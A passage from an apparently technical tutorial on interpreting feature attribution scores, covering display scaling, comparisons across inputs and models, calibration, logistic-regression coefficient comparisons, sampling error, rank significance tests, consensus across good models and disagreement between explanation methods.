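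Colors show ratios poorly, even after careful processing. Ideally, a pixel with twice the score would look twice as bright, but perceived brightness isn't proportional to physical brightness, as Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues note, citing the psychologist Stevens. Captum's text display colors words green for positive scores and red for negative ones, but gives a score of −1 the same lightness as a score of +0.8. It also treats every score above 1 as 1, so words that score 1.5 and 6 in log-odds look equally important.

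Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues asked five eye doctors to judge retinal photographs for signs of diabetic eye disease and then choose between two heat maps of the same attribution scores. For 87 photographs, the doctors preferred an unclipped map to a heavily clipped one by about two to one. The unclipped maps missed important features more often but highlighted irrelevant features less often. For another 51 photographs, the doctors preferred outlines around the main regions to the clipped map, again by about two to one, although the outlines missed important features more often. The study did not establish whether any of these displays made the doctors' diagnoses more accurate.

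## Comparing scores across inputs and across models

Reviewers also have to check statements that compare scores from two explanations, such as "debt counted against Ben more than against Anna" or "the new model relies more on postcode than the old one". Ratios are meaningful within one explanation because changing the unit multiplies all its scores by the same factor. Comparing scores across two explanations requires showing that this factor is the same in both.

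### Two inputs to one model

Using the same model and method for both inputs isn't enough. Four other things have to match.

| What must match | How a mismatch can arise |
|---|---|
| Output scale | The software explains whichever class the model predicts, so one image's scores are about "dog" and the other's about "cat" |
| Reference | The analyst compares each image with a blurred copy of itself |
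| Feature definition | The analyst splits one text into words and the other into sentences |
| Display | The software divides each heat map by its own highest score |

The earlier credit model adds 0.1 to its output for every thousand dollars of income. Anna earns $40,000 and Ben earns $60,000. If the analyst compares both with someone who earns $50,000, income scores −1 for Anna and +1 for Ben. If the analyst instead compares each of them with a typical neighbour, who earns $30,000 in Anna's district and $80,000 in Ben's, the scores are +1 and −2. The statement "income helped Ben more than Anna" is therefore true with the shared reference but not with the separate ones.

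With a shared reference $x'$, the differences between the scores for inputs $x$ and $y$ add up to the difference between their outputs, because $F(x')$ cancels:

$$\sum_i \big[\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(y)\big] = \big[F(x) - F(x')\big] - \big[F(y) - F(x')\big] = F(x) - F(y)$$

But these differences don't always explain why the two outputs differ. In the lender's model $F(x) = 10 + 3x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, an applicant with income and savings has scores of 4 for income and 2 for savings, and an applicant with only income has scores of 3 and 0. The differences, 1 and 2, add up to the 3-point gap between their outputs. Yet both applicants have a steady income, so income can't explain the gap. Using the second applicant as the reference for the first does explain it, and gives the earlier scores of 0 for income and 3 for savings.

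The output scale matters more when comparing scores across inputs than within one explanation. For a model that is additive in log-odds, switching to another increasing scale preserves the signed order of one applicant's features but can reverse a comparison between applicants. Suppose the reference has log-odds of 0. Income adds 2 for Anna, who otherwise matches the reference, and 2.5 for Ben, whose long job tenure adds another 4. In log-odds, income scores higher for Ben. In probability, it scores 0.381 for Anna and 0.220 for Ben, because job tenure alone brings Ben close to certain approval.

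The dominance test used earlier for two features also works for comparing one feature across two inputs. The first pool contains Anna's outputs with income at its actual value and Ben's outputs without it, and the second contains Anna's outputs without income and Ben's with it. Income scores higher for Anna on every increasing scale if and only if the first pool dominates the second. Here the pools are 0, 2, 2, 4 and 0, 0, 2.5, 6.5, so neither dominates, and any comparison must specify the scale. Scores for a single logit are even harder to compare, because the shift that softmax ignores can differ between inputs.

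Rescaling each explanation separately removes the common unit. If income scores 4 and savings scores 2 for Anna, while income scores 0.4 and savings scores 0.3 for Ben, savings mattered more for Anna. After the software divides each explanation by its highest score, savings scores 0.5 for Anna and 0.75 for Ben. The rescaled scores support a different claim, that savings mattered more *relative to income* for Ben.

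### Averages over a dataset

To describe a model as a whole, analysts usually average the absolute scores of each feature over many inputs. For $m$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the average for feature $j$ is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} |\phi_j(x_k)|$$

Averaging absolute scores across inputs treats a rise and a fall of the same size as equally important and gives every input the same weight. It also requires every score to have the same unit. Rescaling each explanation before averaging changes the weights, because an input with small scores then counts as much as one with large scores. Suppose income and savings score 8 and 2 for one applicant and 0.05 and 0.45 for another. Income has the higher average, 4.03 against 1.23. If the analyst converts each explanation to shares before averaging, savings has the higher average, 55% against 45%.

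The average score $I_j$ depends on the inputs in the sample as well as on the model. In a linear model with a single reference, $I_j$ is the size of the feature's weight multiplied by the feature's average distance from the reference. If incomes typically differ from the reference by $5,000 in a town and $20,000 in a city, the model above gives income an average score of 0.5 in the town and 2 in the city. The model treats income identically in both places, so the difference in scores reflects the two populations rather than a change in the model's behavior.

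Averaging the signed scores shows how the explained group as a whole differs from the reference. By completeness, these averages add up to the group's average output minus the reference's average output. If the analyst uses the same people as both the explained group and the reference, this total is zero, and in an additive model every feature's signed average is also zero. Signed averages are therefore useful for comparing refused applicants with approved ones, but not for ranking features when a population is compared with itself.

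A large absolute average doesn't imply that a feature pushes the output in any consistent direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove this with a model of the form

$$f(X_1, X_2) = a\,\big(X_1^2 - \mathbb{E}[X_1^2]\big) + cX_2$$

The two features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and $X_1$ is symmetric around 0. If both are normally distributed, $a = 2$ and $c = 1$, their average absolute scores are 1.94 and 0.80. But in a linear regression of the model's output on the features, $X_1$ has a coefficient of 0, because very high and very low values both raise the output. Kim and colleagues therefore propose reporting regression coefficients alongside the average absolute scores, together with how closely the regression reproduces the model's output. This is a good addition, provided readers don't take a coefficient of 0 to mean that the feature has no effect.

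*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) points out that SHAP summary plots, which show many explanations together, order features by average absolute score rather than by spread or largest score. A feature with a few extreme scores can therefore look more important than its position suggests.

### When one model has larger logits

Suppose model B's logits are twice model A's for every class and every input. The two models always pick the same class, but every Shapley value and Integrated Gradients score for a logit difference is twice as large in B. A feature such as postcode might score 1.5 in A and 3 in B.

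If the lender uses only the predicted class, the scale of the logits is arbitrary. Doubling model A's logits would change no decision but would remove the difference in scores, so "Model B relies more on postcode" is meaningless. If the lender uses the probabilities, the models do differ, since log-odds of 2 mean a probability of 0.881 and log-odds of 4 mean 0.982. But B is more confident about everything, so its larger postcode score is not evidence that it treats postcode specially.

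Switching to probability doesn't cancel the factor. A feature that raises A's log-odds from 0 to 1 adds 0.231 to A's probability and 0.381 to B's. A feature that raises them from 3 to 4 adds 0.029 to A's probability and 0.002 to B's. The more confident model can have the larger or smaller score, depending on the applicant's starting log-odds.

Models differ in the size of their logits. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) shows that continued training can make a network overconfident, so two networks may have different logit sizes because one trained for longer. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) asked language models yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another, then divided the logits for "yes" and "no" by various constants, which left the answers unchanged. Larger constants made Gemma-31B's confidence match its accuracy better, which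 suggests that its original logits were too large. Qwen2.5-72B changed less. The study computed no attribution scores, but its result is a reason not to assume that a word scoring 3 in one model's log-odds has more influence than a word scoring 2 in the other's.

### Calibration, shares and ranks

One fix is to calibrate both models before comparing their scores. A model is calibrated if, among cases to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% turn out positive. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides all logits by one number $T$, chosen so that the probabilities best fit held-out data. Suppose postcode scores 1.2 in model A, which needs no correction, and 2.0 in model B, which needs $T = 2$. Calibration halves the score in B to 1.0, so postcode now scores higher in A than in B.

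Temperature scaling only changes the unit of the scores within a single explanation when those scores are in log-odds. It can change more than the unit when a method uses probabilities. *Calibrate to Interpret* (2022) found that recalibrating image classifiers made one method's maps smoother and improved their results on a test that deletes the highest-scoring pixels.

Attribution methods run a model on partly masked inputs, where it may be miscalibrated even if it is calibrated on ordinary inputs. In *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that the calibration error of three image classifiers tended to grow as more pixels were replaced with zeros. Fitting a separate temperature for each of ten ranges of the share of masked pixels cut the worst error by 85% to 96%. The explanations then agreed better with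 the regions people had marked as important.

These temperatures divide different terms of the Shapley formula by different numbers, so they can change the ratios between feature scores and even the order of the features. That is acceptable for a claim about how much information the features carry about the true class, but it is a problem for a claim about the deployed model, because the deployed model doesn't produce the recalibrated outputs.

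Converting scores to shares is an easier way to make them comparable across models. Ombiro and Shibwabo (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems*, compared seven classifiers that detect shading on solar panels. Their software returned scores in log-odds for two of the models and in probability for the other five, so they divided each feature's average absolute score by the model's total. Panel-side voltage had the largest share in four models, and its share averaged 23% across all seven.

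Dividing each score by the total removes a common factor, but it doesn't correct for the nonlinear relationship between log-odds and probability. In the earlier loan example, debt's share is 28% in log-odds and 19% in probability for the same model. Ombiro and Shibwabo plan to recompute their scores on a common output scale, which would fix this. Their features also overlap. The top feature of one model was the difference between two voltages, which carries almost the same information as the panel voltage itself. The split of credit between such features can differ between models, so a lower share for one feature needn't mean that a model relies less on the underlying signal.

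Ranks discard even more information. They can support "postcode is the top feature in both models" but not "postcode matters more in model B". Scores that test explanations can also be hard to compare across models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) examined a common score for how much a model's output changes as the features an explanation ranks highest are removed. The score's lowest and highest possible values differed between models. Correcting for this substantially changed the ranking of models, but rarely that of attribution methods within a model.

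| Repair | What it cancels | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated log-odds | The factor due to over- or underconfidence | The confidence the deployed model reports |
| Shares of the total | Any common factor | Whether the scores are large or small overall |
| Ranks | Any common factor, and unequal spacing | The sizes of all gaps |
| Cosine similarity | Any common factor | Overall size, and which features differ |

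*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares runs of AI agents by the cosine similarity of their feature attribution scores. The scores explain the predictions of a separate model, which uses twelve features of a run, such as the number of steps, to predict whether the agent will succeed. All scores are in log-odds, so the scores for step count and text length can be compared within a run. But doubling every score in one run would leave its similarity to other runs unchanged, so cosine similarity can't show that the same features mattered twice as much there. The language model's own computation could also be quite different from the separate model's.

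### The same problem in logistic regression

Social scientists have dealt with this problem for decades when comparing logistic regression coefficients. In a logistic regression with a single reference, the score of feature $j$ in log-odds is its coefficient times $x_j - x_j'$, so anything that makes the coefficients incomparable also makes the scores incomparable.

Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, fitted separate regressions to the promotions of 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each published article raised the log-odds of promotion by 0.074 for men and 0.034 for women. For someone with ten more articles than the reference, the article count would therefore get an attribution score of 0.74 in the men's model and 0.34 in the women's, which makes it look as if men got about twice the credit for the same number of articles.

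Allison then imagines that promotion depends on a hidden, continuous suitability for promotion:

$$y^* = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1x_1 + \dots + \alpha_Jx_J + \sigma\varepsilon$$

A person gets promoted if $y^*$ exceeds a threshold. The term $\varepsilon$ stands for everything the data leave out, and $\sigma$ determines how much it matters. Because $\sigma$ can't be estimated separately, logistic regression estimates $\beta_j = \alpha_j/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ acts like a temperature. If unmeasured factors mattered more for women's careers, all the women's coefficients would shrink, even if an article helped both sexes equally. When Allison allowed $\sigma$ to differ, the estimate for men was 26% lower, and the difference in effects was no longer significant ($p = 0.13$). With so few women in the sample, that doesn't show that the effects were equal.

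The coefficients can change even for one group of people. Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, constructed data in which IQ and sex both affect university entry but are unrelated to each other. The coefficient of IQ was 0.80 in a model without sex and 0.99 with it. So two models can both give sensible probabilities but assign IQ different scores, because one includes a variable that the other omits. Calibration doesn't remove this difference. Mood notes that omitting variables of this kind doesn't change the signs of the coefficients or their order within a model.

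Mood reviews several remedies.

| Remedy | What it allows an analyst to compare | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Divide coefficients by the estimated spread of $y^*$ | Models with different variables, fitted to the same sample | Doesn't work between groups |
| Allison's method | Groups | Assumes that at least one variable has the same effect in both |
| Model the spread $\sigma$ explicitly | Groups | Depends on assumptions about the form of the relationship |
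| Average the slope in probability over everyone | Groups and models | Hides nonlinearity and individual differences |
| Fit a linear model to the yes-or-no outcome | Groups and models | Same as above |

*Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit* (Karlson, Holm and Breen, 2012) later added another method for models fitted to the same sample.

Not all of these remedies carry over to neural networks. The first computes the variance of $y^*$ as the variance of the predicted log-odds plus a fixed 3.29 for the unmeasured part. Doubling predicted log-odds that have variance 1 still increases the standardized coefficients by a factor of 1.53, so this remedy doesn't cancel overconfidence. The average slope in probability is more promising. It is the gradient of the probability averaged over the inputs, and you can compute it for two models on the same data. In one of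 Mood's examples, adding an unrelated variable raised the coefficient from 0.63 to 1.01 but left the average slope at 0.14. However, an overconfident model can still have a misleading average slope, and the slope depends on the feature's unit.

Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, reply that the problem exists only for researchers who are interested in the hidden $y^*$. Comparing its coefficients between groups is like measuring one group in inches and the other in centimetres. But if the question is about promotion itself, the log-odds of promotion mean the same thing in both groups. Of the 84 articles they examined that cited Mood and had a yes-or-no outcome, none explicitly distinguished the outcome from a hidden variable behind it. They also criticise Allison's assumption, because different assumptions of this type can fit the data equally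 well but give very different answers.

The reply applies to attribution too. If a lender sets interest rates from the stated log-odds, no hidden scale is involved, and a model in which postcode moves them by 3 gives postcode more effect on the rate than one in which it moves them by 1.5. But "relies more on postcode" usually suggests something about how the model reaches its decisions, and anyone who means that has to explain why log-odds are the right unit for it. The counterpart of Allison's method would be to rescale two models until some feature they supposedly treat alike has the same score in both, which would need independent evidence that they do treat it alike.

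### When a larger effect guarantees a larger score

*Shapley in Context* gives a condition for comparing one feature's scores in two models, called first-order monotonic dominance. The models $f$ and $g$ share the same inputs and the same reference. Suppose that changing feature $\alpha$ from its reference value $x'_\alpha$ to its actual value $\bar{x}_\alpha$ always raises $f$ by at least as much as $g$, whatever the other features $x_\neg$ are:

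$$f(\bar{x}_\alpha, x_\neg) - f(x'_\alpha, x_\neg) \;\ge\; g(\bar{x}_\alpha, x_\neg) - g(x'_\alpha, x_\neg)$$

Then $\alpha$ must score at least as high in $f$ as in $g$. The single-reference Shapley value satisfies this axiom because it averages these differences with the same weights in both models.

One example uses FinBERT, a language model that rates the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1. In otherwise identical sentences about stable earnings, the word "earnings" scores 0.36 for Amazon and 0.61 for Coca-Cola. The two "models" are one network with two company names, so they share a unit. With separately trained networks, whether the axiom's condition holds would depend on the unit, since doubling $g$'s outputs could reverse the inequality, so we can't use the axiom to establish that two units agree.

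In another example, a network sorts a description of the company Upstart into industry sectors, and the paper gives the output for every coalition. Adding "AI" raises the probability of the technology sector from 0.24 to 0.82 without "lending" and from 0.05 to 0.56 with it. The same change lowers the probability of the finance sector from 0.16 to 0.03 without "lending" and from 0.82 to 0.33 with it. The condition holds in both cases, and "AI" scores 0.55 for technology and −0.31 for finance. Because adding "AI" always raises the technology probability and lowers the finance probability, its technology score would stay higher than its finance score even if each sector's probabilities were put on a different increasing scale.

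The guarantee fails for *different* features in different models, such as gross margin for Amazon and earnings for Tesla. Two features are enough to see why:

| Features at their actual values | Output of $f$ | Output of $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 3 | 0 |
| second only | 3 | 2 |
| both | 3 | 4 |

The first feature on its own raises $f$ by 3, and the second on its own raises $g$ by 2. But when the other feature is already present, the first adds nothing to $f$ and the second adds 4 to $g$. The first feature's Shapley value in $f$ is 1.5, and the second feature's in $g$ is 3.

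*Shapley in Context* concludes that such comparisons aren't valid in general. That seems too strong if the models share a unit, because "The second feature has the higher Shapley value in $g$" is then meaningful and true. But this statement doesn't follow from, or imply, anything about the features' effects on their own. The order of the Shapley values would be guaranteed if one feature's smallest effect across all coalitions were larger than the other's largest effect.

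### Making methods explain the same output

Comparisons between attribution methods need the same care, since two methods can disagree just because they explain different outputs. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) took precautions against this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They studied a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They used two small classifiers, one linear and one a neural network, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive.

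Within each classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times the change from the reference all explained the same number, the output before its conversion to a probability. Xie and Al-Moubayed treated only rankings within the same classifier as comparable, because they considered the linear classifier's "log-odds margin" and the neural network's "pre-sigmoid logit" to be different scales. Both are log-odds of a positive review, but the caution is still right because the two classifiers may not be equally confident.

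For the linear classifier, the three methods must give identical scores, which served as a check on the code. For the neural network, their rankings of features by absolute score correlated at 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then increased each feature inside GPT-2 Small, the language model under study, and measured how its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The rankings correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of these changes and had no significant correlation with their direction. Part of the gap may come from the test, because the scores explain the classifier while the intervention deliberately measures the language model.

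The way the scores were averaged probably matters as well. The global scores were signed averages over 2,000 reviews, with 100 other reviews from the same collection as the reference. For the linear classifier, each average is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean values in the two samples. That difference should be close to zero, and its sign depends on which 100 reviews were in the reference. This would explain why the averages had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects and −0.05 with their direction, while the classifier's weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. Scores for individual reviews also predicted direction better than the averages did. Xie and Al-Moubayed infer that averaging destroys information about direction, but a reference group that differed systematically from the explained reviews might have preserved more of it.

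## Allowing for sampling error, retraining and choice of method

A claim can pass the invariance test even when the difference between the scores is smaller than the error in estimating it. Suppose an analyst estimates scores of 2.6 for debt and 2.1 for income, in log-odds. The claim "Measured in log-odds, debt contributed more than income" is meaningful because no change of zero or unit can reverse it. But if a second run of the same software gives 2.2 for debt and 2.3 for income, the analyst doesn't yet know whether the claim is true.

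### Sampling error in Shapley values

An exact Shapley value for a model with 20 features requires outputs for about a million coalitions, so software usually samples. The simplest estimator draws $n$ random orders of the features, takes the set $S_k$ that comes before feature $i$ in each, and averages the changes in output when $i$ joins:

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[v(S_k\cup\{i\}) - v(S_k)\big]$$

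On average the estimate equals the true Shapley value. Its standard error is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the changes and $n$ is the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

The earlier loan example with income, debt and postcode is small enough to compute exactly, which makes the error easy to see. Adding debt raises the log-odds by 1, 2, 5 or 3, depending on which features are already present, and these changes have a standard deviation of 1.38. The changes for income are 2, 3, 3 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.82. The true scores are 2.5 for debt and 2.0 for income. With 20 samples per feature, the standard error of the difference is

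$$\sqrt{\frac{1.38^2 + 0.82^2}{20}} \approx 0.36$$

The true difference is only 0.5, so roughly one run in twelve would put income ahead.

Completeness doesn't reliably expose this error, because KernelSHAP estimates all the scores together and forces them to add up to the right total. In Patel's binning experiment, the scores in all 3,240 KernelSHAP explanations added up to the right total, within rounding error, even though the individual scores changed from run to run.

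The direct check is to rerun the explainer with new random seeds, keeping everything else fixed, and see whether the claim holds each time. When Patel did this on unbinned data, age's KernelSHAP score typically moved by 0.09% of the sum of all the scores' absolute values, and its LIME score by 0.44%. The typical rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME.

Whether two runs should share a seed depends on what the analyst wants to know. Patel used the same seed before and after binning, so much of the random variation cancelled, but used different seeds to measure the noise floor. A change below the floor may therefore be real but too small to distinguish from noise when comparing two runs with different seeds.

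Rerunning an explainer with different seeds reveals only the errors that depend on the seed. If a sample of 40 people represents a larger reference population, each run should draw a new 40, or the analyst will miss the error from sampling. An explainer can also give the same wrong answer on every run, and rerunning it won't reveal that error.

### Testing whether two ranks are distinguishable

If the analyst picked two features before seeing the scores, an ordinary test of the difference between their average scores is enough. Usually, though, people look at the scores first and then make a claim about the highest-scoring feature. Sampling error affects which feature scores highest, so the test has to allow for that selection.

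In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker use a test that asks how surprising the winner's lead would be if a rival's true score were at least as high, given that the winner came first. The analyst computes a p-value against each rival and keeps the largest. When the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, first place is significant at the 5% level if

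$$\frac{\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2/n_1 + \sigma_2^2/n_2}} > 1.96$$

If the analyst chose two features in advance and predicted their order, 1.64 would be enough. If the top-ranked feature passes its test, the analyst tests the second-ranked feature against all those below it, and continues down the ranking until a test fails. A separate procedure checks whether the top $K$ features belong in the top $K$, regardless of their order.

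Suppose the estimates in the loan example, with 20 samples per feature, happen to equal the true scores. Postcode leads debt by 2.0, or 4.6 standard errors, so we can report that postcode scored highest. Debt leads income by only 1.4 standard errors, so it remains unclear which feature came second.

The same formula gives the number of samples needed. For debt and income it is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.5}\right)^2(1.38^2 + 0.82^2) \approx 40$$

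per feature. If the difference were 0.05, it would be about 4,000. These are minimum figures. When the true difference is exactly the one in the formula, the estimated difference falls short of the threshold about half the time, so the 10% buffer that Goldwasser and Hooker suggest is rather small for an analyst who wants a result on the first attempt.

Goldwasser and Hooker tested the procedures on neural networks trained on five datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. The error rate stayed at or below the chosen level in all 60 settings. But many rankings failed the test. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, the single top feature could not pass at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the inputs.

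An analyst shouldn't keep adding samples until an ordinary test succeeds, because each extra check adds another chance of a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker offer a test that stays valid however often the analyst checks, and another method that discards the samples for an unresolved pair of features and draws a larger new set. The second method uses more samples where the scores are close. For one person in the US census data, it needed only 100 samples for marital status, which was clearly ahead, and many more for features near the cut-off.

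Rankings by magnitude need extra care. If a feature's true score is 0 and its standard error is 0.3, the absolute value of its estimate will average about 0.24. It is safer to establish the signs before comparing magnitudes.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, look at how much the scores of two features overlap across runs. They estimate a distribution for each feature's score and define the distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ as

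$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the length of the longest run of top features whose distances exceed a threshold the user sets.

Conti and colleagues ran each explainer 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four datasets. For random forests, SHAP's stable list was at least as long as LIME's for every input in two datasets, and for 74% and 96% of inputs in the other two. On the first two datasets, SHAP gave practically the same scores in every run because the number of samples was large for those problems. The comparison therefore describes the explainers only at the amount of computation used in the study.

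Separability and the rank test can give different answers from the same runs. Suppose two features' scores each vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and their true means differ by $0.5\sigma$. The distance is 0.33, and a single run would reverse the order 36% of the time. But after 50 runs, the averages differ by 2.5 standard errors, which is enough to establish the order. Separability suits a report based on one run, and the rank test suits a report that averages all 50.

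### This model or any good model for the task

Drawing more samples makes the scores for one model more accurate, but a second model trained on the same data with another seed may have different scores even if both sets are computed exactly. This difference is irrelevant to an applicant who asks why the current model refused them. However, "postcode matters for predicting default" is a claim about the task, and one model is weak evidence for it.

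Models can make the same predictions for different reasons. If income ($x_1$) and savings ($x_2$) are always equal in the data, $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ fit equally well but give different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models across 24 datasets. In more than a third of cases, attributions for models with identical predictions gave importance to different features, and attributions for tree-based models differed systematically from those for linear ones. The paper criticizes audits for typically explaining the selected model without checking whether another accurate model would give a different explanation of the decision. This criticism applies to audits that draw conclusions about the task, but the selected model is the right one to explain when auditing the decision itself.

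*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the scores would change if the training data had been slightly different. It keeps a decision tree's structure fixed and adds a few imaginary training cases with unknown outcomes. If 20 of the 60 people in one leaf of the tree have diabetes, the leaf predicts a probability of 20/60. Adding one person would change that to 20/61 or 21/61, depending on whether that person has diabetes. The pessimistic interval for each score covers every way of distributing the imaginary cases among the leaves. A narrower alternative averages the interval's endpoints over random ways of distributing the cases.

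With two imaginary cases, the pessimistic intervals for a patient whom the tree predicted not to have diabetes were:

| Feature | Size of score | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 |
| Body mass index | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 |

The intervals for glucose and body mass index overlap, so their order is uncertain, but both are clearly above age. With the averaged intervals, glucose still ranks above body mass index. For a second patient, glucose ranked first under both methods.

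Zhu and colleagues also retrained each model on 100 random resamples of its data. Features with wider intervals tended to have scores that varied more after retraining, with average rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees and 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests. This supports using the intervals to find unstable scores, but it doesn't show that the intervals are wide enough to contain the retrained scores, because a rank correlation doesn't depend on their absolute width.

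Two scores can also keep the same order even when their intervals overlap. This happens, for example, if one score is always 0.01 above the other and both move up and down together by 0.02. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend computing an interval for the difference between the two scores, but leave a detailed study of this to future work.

### Keeping only what all good models agree on

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) propose a stricter rule for claims about the task. They choose a class of models and a tolerance $\epsilon$, and keep a statement about attribution scores only if it is true of every model in the class whose error on the data is at most $\epsilon$.

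They illustrate the problem with data generated from a known function, which simplifies to

$$f(x) = 1.5x_3 - 4\cos 2x_1 - 4\cos 2x_2$$

The fourth feature has no effect. Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ changes nothing, and the two have the same distribution and the same value in the input being explained, so neither deserves a higher score. Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on 1,000 points. Their typical errors on test data were between 0.47 and 0.62, small beside the outcome's standard deviation of 4.91. Averaging the five networks' outputs gave a model with these Shapley values:

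| Feature | Score in the averaged model | What all five networks agree on |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 4.65 | Positive, and larger than $x_3$'s score |
| $x_1$ | 3.90 | Positive, and larger than $x_3$'s score |
| $x_3$ | 2.23 | Positive |
| $x_4$ | −0.15 | Nothing, since the signs differ |

The averaged model ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$, and so do four of the five networks. The fifth reverses them, but it has the second-lowest error of the five, so there is no good reason to discard it. The consensus rule leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unordered, which is correct for the underlying function. The averaged model still gives $x_2$ a higher score, but it would be a mistake to read this as a finding about the process that generated the data.

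The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. Unanimity guarantees that it is consistent, because if every model ranks A above B and B above C, every model also ranks A above C. Majority voting can produce a cycle. If three models rank the features ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority ranks A above B, a majority ranks B above C, and a majority ranks C above A.

Five networks are only a sample of the good models. If a statement were false for a fifth of all good models, it would still hold for all five networks chosen at random about a third of the time. Laberge and colleagues therefore search the whole set for a counterexample where they can. To check whether feature $i$ always scores lower than feature $j$ when both scores are positive, they find the largest value of $\phi_i - \phi_j$ among models within the tolerance. If it is zero or less, the statement holds. This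 method compares both scores within the same model, so it avoids the problem with separate intervals.

For linear and additive regression, the search has an exact solution. Any score, or difference between two scores, ranges over

$$\text{best-fit value} \pm c\,\sqrt{\epsilon - \epsilon_{\min}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\min}$ is the error of the best-fitting model and $c$ depends on the data and the statement. Allowing four times as much excess error doubles the width of the range.

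In one application, the models predicted house prices from 15 features. For the cheapest house, at $52,000, the best-fitting model gave the lack of a garage a clearly negative score, but the sign was not the same in all the good models. For a house that sold for $466,000, overall quality ranked first in every model, but the areas of the two floors and the garage could not be ranked against one another. The predictions for that house ranged only from $350,000 to $415,000, all below the sale price, so agreement among the models about what raised the price doesn't prove that those were the real reasons for it.

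Consensus can also help when the model of interest is unavailable. Laberge and colleagues fitted models to the scores of COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, and compared a 22-year-old Black man with a 54-year-old white man who had received a lower risk score. Race had a positive score in the best-fitting model but a negative one in some models within 2% of its loss. Age had the largest score in all of these models. The models used seven features, whereas COMPAS uses 137, so Laberge and colleagues rightly present the result as a demonstration, not a finding about COMPAS.

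### How consensus differs from invariance

The consensus rule resembles the invariance test in that both require a statement to hold throughout a set, and both can turn a full ranking into a partial order, as the dominance test did for output scales. But admissible transformations give different descriptions of the same facts, whereas two good models are different objects and may make different predictions. A statement that fails the consensus rule is still meaningful and may be true, while one that fails the invariance test is meaningless until someone names the scale. More data could rule out the models for which a statement is false, but no amount of data would show that Fahrenheit is the right temperature scale.

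The set of good models is also less firmly defined than the set of admissible transformations. Admissible transformations follow from what the output represents, but somebody has to choose the tolerance and the class of models. Raising the tolerance or adding another class can only remove statements. Laberge and colleagues plot the share of possible statements that survive at each tolerance and look for a bend in the curve, where a slightly higher tolerance wouldn't remove many more. For house prices they allowed $200 of extra error. This keeps the method useful, but it lets the number of surviving conclusions influence which models count as good. A reviewer would do better to ask for a tolerance based on the task, such as the largest loss of accuracy the lender would accept, chosen before anyone sees the scores.

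Even with a sensible tolerance, a rule that requires all good models to agree will discard a ranking that 1% of them reverse, although a good model picked at random would almost certainly support it. The rule is reasonable for a claim about every good model. For a claim about what training usually produces, the share of retrained models that agree is more informative, provided that the report says how the models were trained. For example, "Four of five networks ranked $x_2$ higher" is accurate and shows how limited the evidence is.

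Laberge and colleagues prove that every ranking the rule keeps also appears when an analyst averages the scores or the ranks of models within the tolerance. An analyst who switches from averaging to the rule therefore loses some conclusions but does not have to reverse any.

### Disagreement between methods

Two methods can also disagree about the same model. Krishna and colleagues measured how often this happens among six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients), using eight models and four datasets covering criminal justice, credit, news articles and photographs. Sampling error is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement they found, because they increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing appreciably, or used far more than earlier work recommended. For the COMPAS data, which has seven features,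 they computed exact Shapley values from all 128 coalitions.

The methods often disagreed. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple people. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. Requiring the same position is strict, since the rankings ABCD and BADC put no feature in the same position but order four of the six pairs of features the same way.

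Which methods disagree is more informative than how much they disagree. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure rates of change, while the other two methods multiply rates by the feature's value or its distance from the reference.

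The two kinds of score differ even for the earlier linear model of income and job tenure, with the approved reference who earns $50,000 and has seven years in the job.

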